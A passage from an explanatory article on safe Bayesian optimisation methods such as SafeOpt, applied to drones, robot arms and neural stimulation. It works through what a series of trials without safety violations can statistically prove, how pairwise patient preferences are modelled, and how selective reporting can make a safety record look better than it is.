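This is stronger evidence than the 2015 rat test, which only replayed recorded muscle responses. A larger safe region shows that the algorithm identified more stimulation patterns as acceptable, but not that patients recover more movement. Physicians may also have reasons to stop exploring once a treatment works.

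Patients also give a different kind of data from machines. Someone may find it easier to say which of two stimulations felt better than to rate each on a scale. In one common model of such comparisons, which StageOpt's second stage can use, the probability that a patient prefers treatment x to treatment x′ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(x) - f(x'))}}$$

where f is the treatment's benefit to that patient. If the benefits differ by 1, the patient names the better treatment 73% of the time. If they differ by only 0.2, the figure is 55%, hardly better than a coin toss. Comparisons can therefore rule out poor treatments quickly but need many repetitions to separate good ones.

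In a 2022 preprint, Cooper and Netoff applied SafeOpt to deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes implanted in the brain. For this kind of treatment, results from simulated patients need to be judged separately from results in real ones, because the algorithm has to assume how gradually side effects begin, and whoever writes the simulation decides that. A simulation in which side effects grow smoothly doesn't show what happens when a real patient's side effects begin suddenly.

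### What a run without violations can prove

If each trial independently has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of seeing no violation in N trials is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is therefore

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

With no violations in 30 flights, the 95% upper confidence bound on the drone's violation rate is 9.5%. For GoSafeOpt, which had no violations in 150 trials on the robot arm, the bound is 2.0%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a violation.

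SafeOpt's guarantee is much harder to test because it applies to whole runs. The 30 drone flights make up one clean run, which can't rule out a failure rate of 95%. Even three clean runs on the robot arm can't rule out a rate of 63%. To support a failure probability of at most 1% per run, a team would need 299 clean runs, or almost 9,000 drone flights.

A few runs without a safety violation are weak evidence that an algorithm is safe. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, about 29% of SafeOpt runs with β = 2 included a violation on the function where it performed worst. At that rate, three runs in a row would have no violations about 36% of the time.

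These calculations treat trials as independent, but a safe learner chooses each trial using the results of earlier ones. Many of its trials are close to settings that have already proved safe. If only 10 of 30 failure-free trials tested settings with any real risk, the upper bound on the failure rate among risky trials is 26%, not 9.5%.

Trials on the same drone also share the same assumptions, so their outcomes are not independent. Suppose the chosen length scale suits half of all drones, which then never have a violation, while each trial on the other half has a 20% chance of being unsafe. The average violation rate is 10%. If trials were independent at that rate, 30 safe trials in a row would happen only 4% of the time. Here they happen 50% of the time, because a team has an even chance of having a suitable drone. A clean run is therefore strong evidence that the team's own drone is safe,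 but very weak evidence about other drones.

Thirty safe stimulations in each of ten patients are weaker evidence than 300 independent trials, because the main uncertainty may be whether the model suits a particular patient. Even if none of the ten patients has a violation, the method could still fail in up to 26% of similar patients.

Selective reporting can make the record look even better. After the drone crash, the team changed the safety requirement, and the later flights had no failures. Counting only those flights would hide the crash that led to the change. To judge a safety claim, a reader therefore needs to know how many runs came before the reported ones and what the engineers changed in between.

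Comparing each reading with the GP's prediction tests the model more sensitively than checking whether the trial broke a limit. Before each trial, the GP predicts a 95% range for the reading, including noise. If the model is right, about 5% of readings should fall outside their ranges, or one or two in 30 trials. Five or more would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so that many would be a clear warning about the model even if every trial had been safe. This check needs no extra data, but it covers only the settings the algorithm has tried.
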